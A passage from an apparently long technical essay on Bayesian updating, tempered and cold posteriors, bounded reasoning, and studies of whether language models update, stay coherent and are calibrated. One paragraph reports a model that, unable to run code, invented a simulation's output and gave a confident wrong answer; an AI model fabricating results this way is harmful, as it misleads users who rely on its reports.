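The divergence is 0.046 for the 50% hypothesis and 0.227 for the 90% hypothesis. Over 100 typical tosses, the difference of 0.181 per toss multiplies the odds in favor of the 50% hypothesis by about 74 million. The prior affects only the starting point, so under fairly general conditions the posterior ends up on the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, however bad that hypothesis is. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) describes the same result for whole statistical models. If the true model is missing from the list, Bayesian averaging eventually selects the single model nearest to it.

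The nearest hypothesis in this sense may not have the best Brier score. In the earlier example of machines that fail 1% of the time, an agent choosing between failure rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20 would settle on 1 in 20, which has the worse Brier score.

Exact updating still guarantees that the agent's total log score is at most ln 2, or 0.69, above that of its better hypothesis, because the agent gives any sequence of tosses at least half the probability that hypothesis gives it. This is a good result if the better hypothesis predicts well, but here it doesn't. After 100 typical tosses, the exact agent's total is about 5.3 above that of someone who knows the true chance, while the total of the agent that never updates is only 0.6 above it. The guarantee doesn't limit how much worse the exact agent can score than the agent that never updates, because the latter's fixed forecast of 0.7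 isn't one of the hypotheses.

The agent can see from its own record that it gives heads a 50% probability while heads come up 65% of the time, so the obvious repair is to add hypotheses. *What Keeps a Bayesian Awake At Night?* (Bruinsma, Foong and Turner, 2021) recommends using Bayesian inference to work out the consequences of a set of assumptions, then revising the assumptions if the consequences look wrong. This is easy with a coin, but in a model of the climate or of human disease, nobody knows which hypothesis is missing.

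A cruder repair is to stop some evidence from affecting some beliefs. *Better together?* (Jacob, Murray and colleagues, 2017) discusses large models built from parts, where one bad part can spoil the conclusions of the others. Drug researchers, for example, often trust their model of what the body does to a drug more than their model of what the drug does to the body, so they use the first to inform the second but not the reverse. Jacob and colleagues propose using log scores to decide whether to block evidence in this way, and their candidates include the prior with no updating.

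### Giving the evidence less weight

*Tempered updating* raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

$$\text{tempered posterior}\;\propto\;\text{prior}\times\text{likelihood}^{\,\eta}$$

Raising the likelihood to a power η gives Bayes' rule when η = 1 and no updating when η = 0. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) showed that a value in between can predict well where exact updating predicts badly. They simulated points scattered around a flat line, but placed about half of them exactly on the line, at the origin. Their model allowed polynomial curves of degree up to 50 and wrongly assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. The flat line was among the hypotheses, had substantial prior probability and was the closest to the true distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence. But as data accumulated, the posterior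 moved towards more and more complicated curves, and its predictions had large squared errors.

The points that lay exactly on the line caused the harm, since exact updating worked very well without them. Each curve in the model has the same noise everywhere, but a mixture of curves can be more certain at some inputs than at others. The mixture can therefore imitate the uneven noise and get a better log score than any single curve, even though its average prediction wiggles. Grünwald and van Ommen accept that standard updating is fine if only the log score matters. Their remedy, *SafeBayes*, tries several learning rates. For each rate, it predicts every data point from the earlier ones and averages the log scores of the individual curves instead of scoring the mixture. On 100 data points, it chose a learning rate of about 0.4 and predicted well.

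Tempering does much less for the coin. With η = 0.1 the agent still becomes just as sure of the 50% hypothesis, but it needs ten times as many tosses. To keep forecasting 0.65 it would have to reduce η in proportion to 1/n as the number of tosses n grows. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*. Once there is enough data for the posterior to concentrate, every learning rate within a fixed range gives almost the same predictions, whether or not the model is correct. Tempering can therefore improve predictions in small samples, or where the posterior concentrates slowly or in the wrong place, but it can't add a hypothesis that the model lacks.

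Bruinsma and colleagues object that using a learning rate obscures what the likelihood means and gives up the arguments that justified Bayes' rule. The rate also has to be chosen. One recent proposal was to choose it by comparing the real data with data simulated from the tempered posterior. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that in the standard linear model with Gaussian noise, this check can't distinguish one learning rate from another.

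### Scoring the average forecast

The coin agent's best forecast from its two hypotheses is a mixture that puts 37.5% of the weight on the 90% hypothesis, which gives exactly 0.65. Exact updating moves away from this mixture because it scores each hypothesis separately on how well it predicts. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, score the averaged forecast instead.

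| Weight on the 90% hypothesis | Average of the two log scores | Log score of the averaged forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.375 | 0.761 | 0.647 |
| 0.5 | 0.784 | 0.653 |
| 1 | 0.874 | 0.874 |

The Bayesian posterior is the set of weights that minimises the middle column plus a penalty for departing from the prior, which matters less as data accumulate. McLatchie and colleagues minimise the last column plus a similar penalty. Both methods converge on the true hypothesis if there is one. When no hypothesis is true, the new method's weights converge to the mixture that predicts best and stay spread out, however much data arrives.

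The weight on a hypothesis is now less like a credence and more like the share of the data that the hypothesis describes best. An agent can put 37.5% on the 90% hypothesis without thinking there is a 37.5% chance that this is a 90% coin, a possibility that more tosses would soon rule out. The method also has no simple rule for combining the old weights with a new observation, so an agent generally has to keep its data, a serious drawback if its memory is limited.

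### The cold posterior debate

For a few years, experiments on neural networks seemed to show that the exact posterior was a bad target even in routine problems. A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over its parameters and averages the predictions of many parameter settings. Researchers can sharpen the posterior over parameters into a "cold" posterior by raising it to the power 1/T, where T is a *temperature* below 1. At T = 1/2, the credence in the biased coin after three heads in the original example would be 0.944 instead of 0.804, as if the agent had counted each toss twice. Sharpening does the opposite of Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, which gives evidence less weight.

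Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, trained one network to classify small photographs and another to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. On both tasks, the exact posterior (T = 1) predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. Lowering T improved accuracy and the log score, and for the photographs the improvement persisted down to T = 0.0001. It also improved the Brier score and expected calibration error. Earlier papers had used cold posteriors without drawing attention to them, in one case because of a programming mistake. Wenzel and colleagues also tested their sampling method on artificial data drawn from the prior, where T = 1 did best, as the theory requires. They concluded that if the true posterior predicts badly, more accurate approximations to it may be of little use.

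Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, repeated the comparison with a much more careful form of MCMC. Their photograph run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary training passes through the data. T = 1 beat ordinary training and large ensembles of networks on both tasks. They also varied the temperature on the film reviews, and T = 1 had the best accuracy and log score. They traced most of the earlier effect to *data augmentation*, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image. When they switched it off in Wenzel and colleagues' code, the effect disappeared. Altered copies carry some extra information that the standard likelihood doesn't account for, so a sharper posterior may be reasonable when they are used.

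The same study gave a different reason to doubt the posterior as a target. On photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions, the careful sampler did worse than all the methods that used less computation, and under heavy corruption it did worse than a single ordinary network. Cooling improved its results on corrupted photographs. The samples may not represent the exact posterior, since separate runs gave different results for some parameters, but about 91% of the predicted probabilities for ordinary photographs were closely similar across runs.

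Later papers mostly attribute the cold posterior effect to the assumptions or the approximation rather than to Bayes' rule. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) notes that standard image collections leave out ambiguous pictures. If a picture is included only when several people agree on its label, that label provides as much evidence as several independent ones, which has much the same effect as cooling. Adding random errors to the labels made the cold posterior effect vanish and eventually reverse. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) similarly argues that the usual likelihood overstates how ambiguous the labels are, and proposes one that represents their ambiguity directly, so no cooling is needed.

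Zhang (2024) proves in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* that cooling can help only if the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning that it fits even the training data less well than it could. He also shows that every tempered posterior is the exact posterior of some other model. In the coin example, counting each toss twice gives the same credences as believing that the biased coin lands heads 94% of the time and multiplying its prior odds by 1.36 for every toss. That prior is hard to regard as anyone's opinion before the evidence, because it depends on how many tosses there will be.

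*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) still described the cold posterior effect as not completely explained. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, November 2026) compared seven approximate methods and four families of priors on three image collections, without data augmentation. The choice of prior made little difference. Cooling helped a great deal with variational methods that treat every parameter as independent, and much less with methods that use a group of interacting networks. One likely reason is that the independence assumption can make predictions too uncertain, which cooling partly corrects. A cold posterior that scores well under that assumption is therefore weak evidence against the exact posterior, because cooling may be compensating for the approximation.

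### Probabilities for mathematical facts

A correct set of hypotheses doesn't help an agent that can't work out what they imply. A coherent agent is *logically omniscient*, meaning that it gives a credence of 1 to every theorem that follows from axioms it is sure of. Shown a 100-digit number, it gives the claim that the number is prime a credence of 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

A bounded agent can assign sensible probabilities without being omniscient. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime, and nearly all primes are odd, so a random 100-digit odd number has a probability of about 0.0087 of being prime. An agent that says 0.0087 every time is calibrated but has no resolution. If it tries dividing each number by the odd primes below 100, it can rule out about 76% of the numbers and raise its credence to 0.036 for the rest. It stays calibrated, and its expected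 log score falls from 0.050 to 0.037.

A better test, Miller–Rabin, does some arithmetic with a randomly chosen number in each round. A prime always passes, and a composite number passes each round with probability at most 1/4. By Bayes' rule, ten passes in a row raise the credence from 0.0087 to more than 0.9998. The agent has updated correctly on the results of its own calculations, although an omniscient agent would have learned nothing from them.

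I. J. Good, who proposed the log score, used the name *dynamic probability* for a probability that changes through thinking alone, without new observations. In chess, for example, the position on the board already determines the result of perfect play, yet a player's credence in winning rightly changes during analysis. Ian Hacking's *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) proposed replacing logical possibilities with personal ones. On his account, something remains possible for an agent until the agent knows it is false, even if its falsehood follows from other things the agent knows. Someone who hasn't calculated a remote digit of π can therefore give each of the ten candidates a credence of 1/10.

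Hacking's proposal permits such credences but gives little guidance on which to hold. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) supplies a standard and an algorithm that meets it. The algorithm gives each mathematical claim a credence and revises it every day as a theorem prover produces more proofs. The credences serve as prices at which imaginary traders, each a program that runs in polynomial time, can buy and sell bets. The credences meet the standard if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The Dutch book argument for coherence, by contrast, allows the bookie unlimited computation.

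This standard has strong consequences:

- The credence in each claim converges, and in the limit the credences are coherent, with every provable claim at 1.
- If a fast program can list a series of theorems, the algorithm learns to give each one a high credence by the day it appears on the list, even if its proof would take far longer to find.
- If a series of claims looks random to every fast program, the credences approach the frequency of true claims. For digits of π too remote to compute, they would approach 1/10.

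All of these guarantees concern the long run. A trader can still make a limited profit, so the credences may be poor on any particular day, and there is no general bound on how long an agent must wait for good ones. The algorithm also has to simulate more and more traders and find prices that none of them can exploit, which makes it far too slow for practical use. Its existence proves that a machine can have reasonable credences about mathematics without being omniscient, but it isn't a method that a bounded agent can run.

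### The best score within a budget

For mathematical claims, the lowest possible expected penalty is zero, so an agent's whole penalty is divergence from the omniscient answer. That divergence is not very informative, because it doesn't distinguish an agent that ignored an easy test from one that faced an infeasible calculation. A fairer benchmark is the best expected score that any predictor with the same computational budget can reach.

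Yilun Xu and colleagues (2020) formalised this idea in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They take a set 𝒱 of permitted predictors, for example all networks of a certain size, and define the best expected log score within it:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\big[-\ln f(Y\mid X)\big]$$

X is the predictor's input and Y is the outcome it predicts. *Predictive 𝒱-information* is the amount by which access to X improves the best score that a predictor in 𝒱 can achieve. If 𝒱 contains every possible predictor, the exact posterior predictive achieves the best score.

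| What a predictor of primality may use | Best expected log score | 𝒱-information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the number | 0.050 | 0 |
| Whether an odd prime below 100 divides it | 0.037 | 0.0125 |
| Everything, with unlimited computation | 0 | 0.050 |

In standard information theory, processing a message can never add information about its subject. It can add usable information, though. Decrypting a message, for example, makes its contents available to a reader who couldn't have broken the code. Thinking has the same effect in the primality example. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) extended the measure of usable information to single examples, which lets researchers see which questions are hard for a given kind of model.

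The benchmark makes sense only for a range of questions. For a single question, the best program within any budget simply prints the right answer without calculating anything. Even over a range, a permitted predictor might contain a table of answers that took years to compile. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi et al., 2026) addresses this by limiting the predictor's running time and counting the length of its program as part of the total.

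The benchmark usually can't be computed exactly, because finding the best predictor in a large set is hard. But as with the exact posterior, if another predictor scores better than the agent, the agent falls short of the benchmark by at least the difference in their scores, provided the other predictor stays within the same budget.

### Judging approximations by what they achieve

Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, argues that closeness to the true posterior is the wrong way to judge even approximate Bayesian methods. He starts from the familiar problem that the traditional arguments for Bayes' rule don't rank approximations, although approximate inference is "the only kind anybody does".

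Choosing the approximation nearest to the posterior requires a measure of distance, and Farquhar points out that there are many. The Kullback–Leibler divergence can run in either direction, and other measures exist. Each can compare a network's parameters, the functions they produce or its predictions. These choices can give opposite answers. If a posterior has two separate peaks, the best bell curve covers one peak under one direction of the divergence and spreads over both under the other. Distances between parameters can be especially misleading, because very different parameters can produce the same predictions. Farquhar proves that a wide network with at least two hidden layers can come arbitrarily close to any distribution of predictions, even if the approximation treats every parameter as independent.

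He concludes that an evaluator also needs a source of data and a measure of how good each result is. The evaluator can then judge an approximation by its average utility on new data, with the log score as a general-purpose choice of utility. He also recommends tasks that depend on abilities Bayesian reasoning should provide, such as *continual learning*, in which a system has to absorb new data without forgetting the old, and *active learning*, in which it chooses which examples would be most useful to have labelled.

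The obvious objection is that the verdict then depends on the tasks chosen. In *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making*, Morais and Pillow (2022) illustrate this with a nuclear reactor, although they use the example to argue for fitting approximations to decisions. The operator's posterior for the temperature has a large safe peak and a small dangerous one. Standard approximations miss the small peak, so the operator leaves the reactor running. Their approximation, which takes into account the losses from each possible mistake, looks like a poor match to the posterior but leads the operator to shut the reactor down, which is the right decision. They write that changing the losses does not change the posterior but may change the best approximation to it.

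Suppose the exact probability of a meltdown is 5% and a shutdown costs 1. One approximation says 0% and another says 30%.

| Stated probability | Expected cost if a meltdown costs 10 | Expected cost if a meltdown costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 (leave on) | 5 (leave on) |
| 30% | 1 (shut down) | 1 (shut down) |
| 5% (exact) | 0.5 (leave on) | 1 (shut down) |

Which approximation is better depends on how bad a meltdown would be, while the exact answer is at least as good as either in both cases. Using a general-purpose score doesn't remove this dependence, because each proper scoring rule weights the possible decisions differently. Here, 0% does better than 30% under the Brier score but worse under the log score.

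Farquhar's own experiments support the reply. When he removed a statistical bias from a standard active-learning test, the ranking of the approximations could reverse. He accepts that success on chosen tasks never guarantees success on others, even very similar ones, and suggests testing each desired ability in a wide range of settings. That seems the best available policy for an evaluator who doubts the model or can't compute the posterior. But when the model is sound and the future decisions are unknown, closeness to the exact predictive probabilities still has an advantage, because someone who has those probabilities can make the best decision whatever the losses turn out to be.

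## Whether language models update their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires

Researchers can compare an AI system's updating with Bayes' rule without waiting for real-world outcomes. They can give the system a problem with a known prior and likelihood, compute the exact posterior, and measure how far the system's answer is from it. They can also check whether the system's credences are consistent with one another, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

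### Small networks on problems with exact answers

Agarwal and colleagues tested small *transformers*, the type of neural network behind current language models, on problems with known posteriors. In one task, each example uses a new random one-to-one mapping of the numbers 1 to 20 onto themselves. The network sees some pairs, such as 3 → 17 and 8 → 2, and then gives a probability for each possible output of a new input. Under the exact posterior, outputs that have already appeared have probability 0, and the rest are equally likely. After 16 pairs, for example, each of the four remaining outputs has probability 1/4. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such mappings, too many for the network to memorise.

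Another task uses a *hidden Markov model*, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. At the start of each example, the network receives a new set of probabilities for the moves and symbols. To predict the next symbol well, it has to keep revising its credences about the hidden state as the state changes and new symbols appear.

Transformers with about 2.7 million parameters came very close to the exact answers. The entropy of their predictions differed from the exact entropy by an average of 0.003 bits for the mappings and 0.000075 bits for the hidden Markov models. One bit is 0.693 in the natural units used so far. Two distributions can have the same entropy and still disagree, as forecasts of 70% and 30% do, so the researchers also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They added a linear regression task, in which a smaller transformer had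 to predict a new point from six noisy ones.

| Task | Divergence from the exact answer | Forecast for a fair coin with the same divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping, new inputs | 0.0008 | 52% |
| Hidden Markov model | 0.0001 | 50.7% |
| Linear regression | 0.034 | 63% |

The hidden Markov network trained on 20-step sequences. On 50-step sequences, its entropy error grew to 0.029 bits, with no jump after step 20. This suggests that it learned an update it could repeat, rather than a fixed 20-step calculation.

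The networks were trained on the log score, with endless examples of the task they would be tested on. How close a network came to the exact answer still depended on its design and on the task. An LSTM is an older design that reads a sequence step by step into a fixed-size memory. Mamba is a newer design in which the input controls what the memory keeps. In the recall task, the network receives a list of 16 pairs and must give the partner of a given item.

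| Network | Entropy error, mappings (bits) | Entropy error, hidden Markov models (bits) | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Plain feedforward network | 1.85 | 0.40 | no better than chance |

The transformer's hidden Markov error is larger here because the researchers had not tuned the network in this comparison for the task. The LSTM does well on mappings, where it only has to store which outputs have appeared. It fails when it has to update its beliefs about a changing state or retrieve an earlier item, although different training might have helped.

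Agarwal and colleagues limit their claim to predictions about the hidden variables of a task. The networks don't have a posterior over their own parameters, and it is not yet known whether large language models contain similar mechanisms.

### Inferring what kind of rule produced the data

In those tasks the network does not have to infer what kind of process produced the data. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) tests whether a transformer can infer that too. Suppose a function on the numbers 0 to 15 is equally likely to be a shift, which adds the same amount to every input and wraps round after 15, or a random one-to-one mapping. The network is given 0 → 5, 1 → 6 and 2 → 7. After the first pair, the other two are certain under a shift but have probabilities of 1/15 and 1/14 under a random mapping. The data therefore favour a shift by 210 to 1, and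 its posterior probability is 0.995.

A transformer with 2.8 million parameters learned this task with an average entropy error of 0.12 bits, and one with 152 million parameters reached 0.005 bits. The researchers then replaced the numbers with symbols whose meanings changed in every example, and put a key to the symbols at the start. This change doesn't affect the exact posterior, but the network's error rose to 1.28 bits, and a network with 316 million parameters did barely better.

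A separate network learned to translate the symbols perfectly, so reading the key was not the obstacle. But a network that had to translate and then add got only 18.6% of answers right, compared with 6.25% for guessing. When each symbol kept one meaning throughout training, the error on the original task fell to 0.009 bits.

The same small transformer easily handled changing symbols when the rule was that inputs and outputs swap in pairs, so that 3 → 9 implies 9 → 3, which can be checked just by matching symbols. It failed on rules of the form *y = ax + b* (with wrap-around), even when it saw ordinary numbers. A network nine times larger did no better, though the researchers did not try every training method that had helped with shifts. Near-exact updating on one family of problems is therefore poor evidence about a closely related family, as Kwisthout and colleagues warned about approximate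 algorithms in general.

### Large language models against an exact posterior

Large language models learn mostly from human text, so researchers who want to test how they update beliefs have to supply an inference problem. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had models recommend flights to a simulated traveller. In each of five rounds, the model chose one of three flights and then learned which one the traveller preferred. The model was not told the traveller's tastes in departure time, duration, stops and price. There were only 624 possible sets of tastes, so a simple program, the Bayesian Assistant, could apply Bayes' rule exactly after each round.

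The researchers tested eight models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini, on new sets of flights after each round. All ended well below the Bayesian Assistant, and most barely improved after the first round. Human participants, who played with 48 of the travellers, improved from 39% to 47%.

The researchers then trained three of the smaller models further on example conversations. Some versions imitated an assistant that always knew the traveller's choice, and others imitated the Bayesian Assistant, mistakes included. The results for Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, were typical:

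| Assistant | Accuracy after round 1 | Accuracy after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, original | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2, trained on correct choices | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2, trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

The models learned more from the Bayesian Assistant's guesses than from correct answers, even though the guesses were often wrong in early rounds. This is probably because a guess reflects the evidence so far, while the correct answer depends on tastes that nobody could yet have inferred. The training also improved accuracy on tasks the model had not practised. Gemma's final accuracy rose from 37% to 66% on hotels and from 54% to 73% on shopping for real products.

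Accuracy is a coarse measure of updating, because a model can pick the right flight even when its credences are badly wrong. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) compared full posteriors. Their prompts described invented proteins and gave the prior, the probabilities of every measurement and the results so far. The model had to give the probability of each protein. In one example, a single measurement left two of four proteins plausible. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, answered once immediately and once in *reasoning* mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps first.

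| Protein | Immediate answer | Answer after reasoning | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xylocorein | 0.643 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| Nebulase | 0.357 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

The immediate answer favours the right hypothesis but gives it odds of less than 2 to 1, where the evidence supports 29 to 1. Its divergence from the posterior is 0.32. The stronger models typically answered this way without reasoning, while weaker ones did little better than chance. Poor updating also led models to choose poor experiments. Models without reasoning ended with at least 0.3 less probability on the true hypothesis, on average, than an exact updater choosing its own experiments.

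Reasoning alone was not enough when the likelihood had no formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly concluded that it needed to simulate, but it could not run code, so it made up the simulation's output and assigned 85% probability to a protein whose posterior probability was about 26%. When told not to simulate, it assigned zero probability to two proteins whose posterior probabilities totaled 42%. With access to Python, it wrote a correct simulation, and all four of its probabilities were within 0.015 of the reference values.

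These are strong results for a mid-sized open model and a model from 2025, but the prompts contain every number that Bayes' rule needs. The results show that a model can carry out an update once someone has specified the problem. A model that reads a medical history or a news report has to estimate the likelihoods itself, and there is no agreed posterior to compare its answer with.

### Betting against a model's probabilities

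In such cases a tester can still look for a Dutch book by treating a model's stated probabilities as its prices for bets. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a model assigned probabilities to a stock's next daily return, measured in standard deviations. The model gave 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833.

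A bookie can buy a third of a $1 ticket on each of the narrow ranges for a total of 26.1 cents and sell a third of a ticket on the wide range for 27.2 cents. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, leaving a profit of 1.1 cents. Andrews and Sarkar's measure of incoherence is the largest profit a bookie can guarantee when the stakes add up to one ticket. The probabilities can be made coherent by moving each of them by at most this amount, and no smaller limit would work. In the example, this means raising the probability of each narrow range by 0.011 and lowering that of the wide range by 0.011.

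They asked 15 models about 14 such events for each of 100 combinations of stock and date, with every question in a separate chat. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with average Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

Fixing the incoherence wouldn't necessarily fix the forecasts, despite this correlation. For GPT-OSS-120B on a day with a guaranteed profit of 0.002, the guaranteed improvement in its average Brier score is at most 0.000004, because that improvement depends on the square of the adjustment to the forecasts.

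GPT-OSS-120B became more incoherent when the prompt included "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", and such irrelevant remarks could increase its incoherence tenfold. Randomness was not the main cause of the incoherence, since 95% of the model's answers were identical across five repetitions. The incoherence almost disappeared when the model answered all 14 questions in one chat.

Filbry and colleagues found a similar difference with questions about future events. When related questions were asked in separate chats, the answers to most sets produced a Dutch book for almost every model and type of check. In a single chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4. The researchers take this to mean that the models can apply the laws of probability but have no lasting set of beliefs that they use in every chat. Coherence within one chat may be weak evidence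 about what a model believes, because a model that can see its earlier answers can make the next one consistent with them.

Training on text may cause some of the disagreement between chats. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) imagines two equally common authors, one who asserts a claim and one who denies it. Suppose the first wrote 70% of the text in a formal style and the second wrote 70% of the text in a casual style. A model with the best possible log score on this text gives the claim a probability of 0.7 after a formal question and 0.3 after a casual one. A bookie can then sell the model a ticket on the claim for 70 cents and buy it back for 30. The model is right to treat style as evidence about who wrote a text, but the style of a user's question is not evidence about whether the claim is true.

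A coherent model can still be badly wrong, like Kadane's forecaster who was sure of rain on every odd-numbered day. Training a model for coherence may produce unfounded certainty instead of better beliefs. In Dragonevskiy's experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model reached almost zero measured incoherence while being nearly certain about most items.

### Whether a credence drifts

Coherence also constrains how credences move. If an agent expected to be more confident tomorrow, on average, it should already be more confident today. The *martingale property* makes this exact: today's credence equals the expected value of tomorrow's,

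$$\mathbb{E}\big[c_{t+1}\mid \text{everything known at time } t\big]=c_t$$

In the coin example, the exact agent's forecast of heads is 0.65 before any toss. It will move to 0.685 if the coin lands heads and 0.586 if it lands tails, and the average weighted by the chance of each result, 0.65 × 0.685 + 0.35 × 0.586, is 0.65 again. An agent that always adopts the likelier hypothesis would move to 0.8 or 0.5, and the average weighted the same way is 0.695. Before the toss, it can therefore expect its forecast to rise by 0.045. But an agent that stays at 0.65 whatever it sees also has the martingale property, so passing this test doesn't show that a model learns from evidence.

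In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested two language models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and OLMo 3 (7 billion). They had each model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. Those answers are the model's own guesses and contain no new information about the world, so under Bayes' rule the average probability of each option should stay the same from one answer to the next. In their main example with Llama 3.1, the average probabilities shifted markedly over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

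Two remedies reduced the drift. One puts a few independently drawn answers, called seeds, into the prompt first. The other trains the model further so that its early predictions match its later ones. The effects on Llama's answers to a set of common-sense questions were mixed:

| Method | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 50% | 0.127 | 1.52 |
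| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78% | 0.197 | 0.88 |
| Further training and five seeds | 77% | 0.067 | 0.79 |

Seeds made the model's beliefs steadier and its answers far more accurate, but its calibration got worse. Kim and colleagues note that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but doesn't ensure calibration. A constant average doesn't establish the martingale property either, because upward drift after some answers can offset downward drift after others.

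### The size of a model's updates

A model's own probabilities also imply how far each piece of evidence should move it. Bayes' rule says that the change in the log odds between two hypotheses equals the logarithm of their likelihood ratio:

$$\ln\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)}-\ln\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}=\ln\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}$$

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured the two sides of Bayes' rule separately. In one example, a sentence about the speaker's favourite author could end with "William Shakespeare" or "Jane Austen". They measured the probability a model gave each name, with and without an earlier remark that the speaker prefers "social observers", and the probability it gave that remark after each name. They repeated this for 6,460 combinations in models with up to 14.8 billion parameters that had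 been trained only to predict text.

Across the tabulated models, the actual change in log odds agreed in direction with the change implied by the model's likelihoods in 64% to 76% of cases, and the correlation between the two ranged from 0.48 to 0.74. Larger models generally did better, but every model updated too little. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the actual change in log odds rose by only 0.46 for each unit of change that its likelihoods implied. An agent that updated this weakly on three heads in the coin example would have a credence of 0.66 in the biased coin instead of 0.80, the same as under tempered updating with a learning rate of 0.46.

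The true shortfall may be smaller, because noise in the measured likelihoods flattens a fitted slope, and the correlations imply plenty of noise. Imran and colleagues suspect that the evidence phrases also matter, since the models assigned them much lower probabilities than the authors' names. Their main measure, the correlation, can miss a shortfall entirely, because a model that always moved exactly half as far as it should would still get a perfect 1.

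### Whether stated probabilities guide choices

All these tests treat an output as the model's credence, either a number it states or the probability it assigns to certain words. Imran and colleagues say it is unclear whether word probabilities reflect the beliefs that guide a model's actions, and two of the other studies give reason for doubt.

Qiu and colleagues asked their models to rate the traveller's preferences on a scale from 1 to 5, and then calculated which flight those ratings favoured. These calculated choices were generally more accurate than the models' direct recommendations. So the models could report information about the traveller's preferences that they did not fully use when recommending flights.

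Dalal and colleagues got different results from two ways of reading GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on the rule that inputs and outputs swap in pairs. Its next-word probabilities pointed to the correct number 21% of the time. When the prompt told it to think step by step, its final answers were correct only 9% of the time, close to the 6% expected from guessing. The study used one prompt and small samples, and the newer models in Filbry and colleagues' tests updated much better after reasoning, so the direction of the gap may not generalise.

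A tester can check directly whether an AI agent acts on the probabilities it states. If a model gives a 5% chance of rain, the tester can ask it in a separate chat whether to carry an umbrella, with payoffs that make carrying it worthwhile only if the chance of rain is above 10%. If the model decides to carry it, it is using a different probability or none at all.

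## How well calibrated AI systems are

The probabilities an AI system states are useful only if they roughly match how often its answers are correct, even if the system acts on them. Researchers test this by asking a system many questions, recording a probability for each answer and scoring those probabilities against the correct answers. The results depend on how they obtain the probabilities, how hard the questions are and who chose them.

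### Three ways to get a probability

Suppose a language model answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a researcher can read off the probability it gave to "Canberra". The researcher can also ask the model how sure it is, and the number it writes is its *verbalized confidence*. Or they can ask the question twenty times and count how often the model answers "Canberra".

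These numbers can differ because they measure different things. A token probability depends on wording as well as content, so "Canberra" can have a low probability as the first word because the model might equally well begin with "The capital is". If the model has just written out an argument for Canberra, the probability of that word is close to 1 even if the argument is poor. Verbalized confidence is also generated text, so it can reflect the phrasing of the request or how people usually express certainty. Agreement among repeated answers measures how much the answers vary, so a model that always gives the wrong answer "Sydney" has perfect agreement. With twenty answers, the agreement rate also has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points.

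Most of the results below use verbalized confidence, partly because companies often don't release their models' token probabilities, while anyone can ask a model how confident it is.

Even small changes in the request can matter. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six models multiple-choice questions and asked about each of the four options in turn. In one method, the model judged whether the option was correct and the researchers read the probability of the token "true". In the others, the model wrote a percentage or chose one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers. These are the Brier scores for two of the models:

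| Method | Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.183 | 0.317 |
| Written percentage | 0.250 | 0.646 |
| Phrase | 0.382 | 0.381 |

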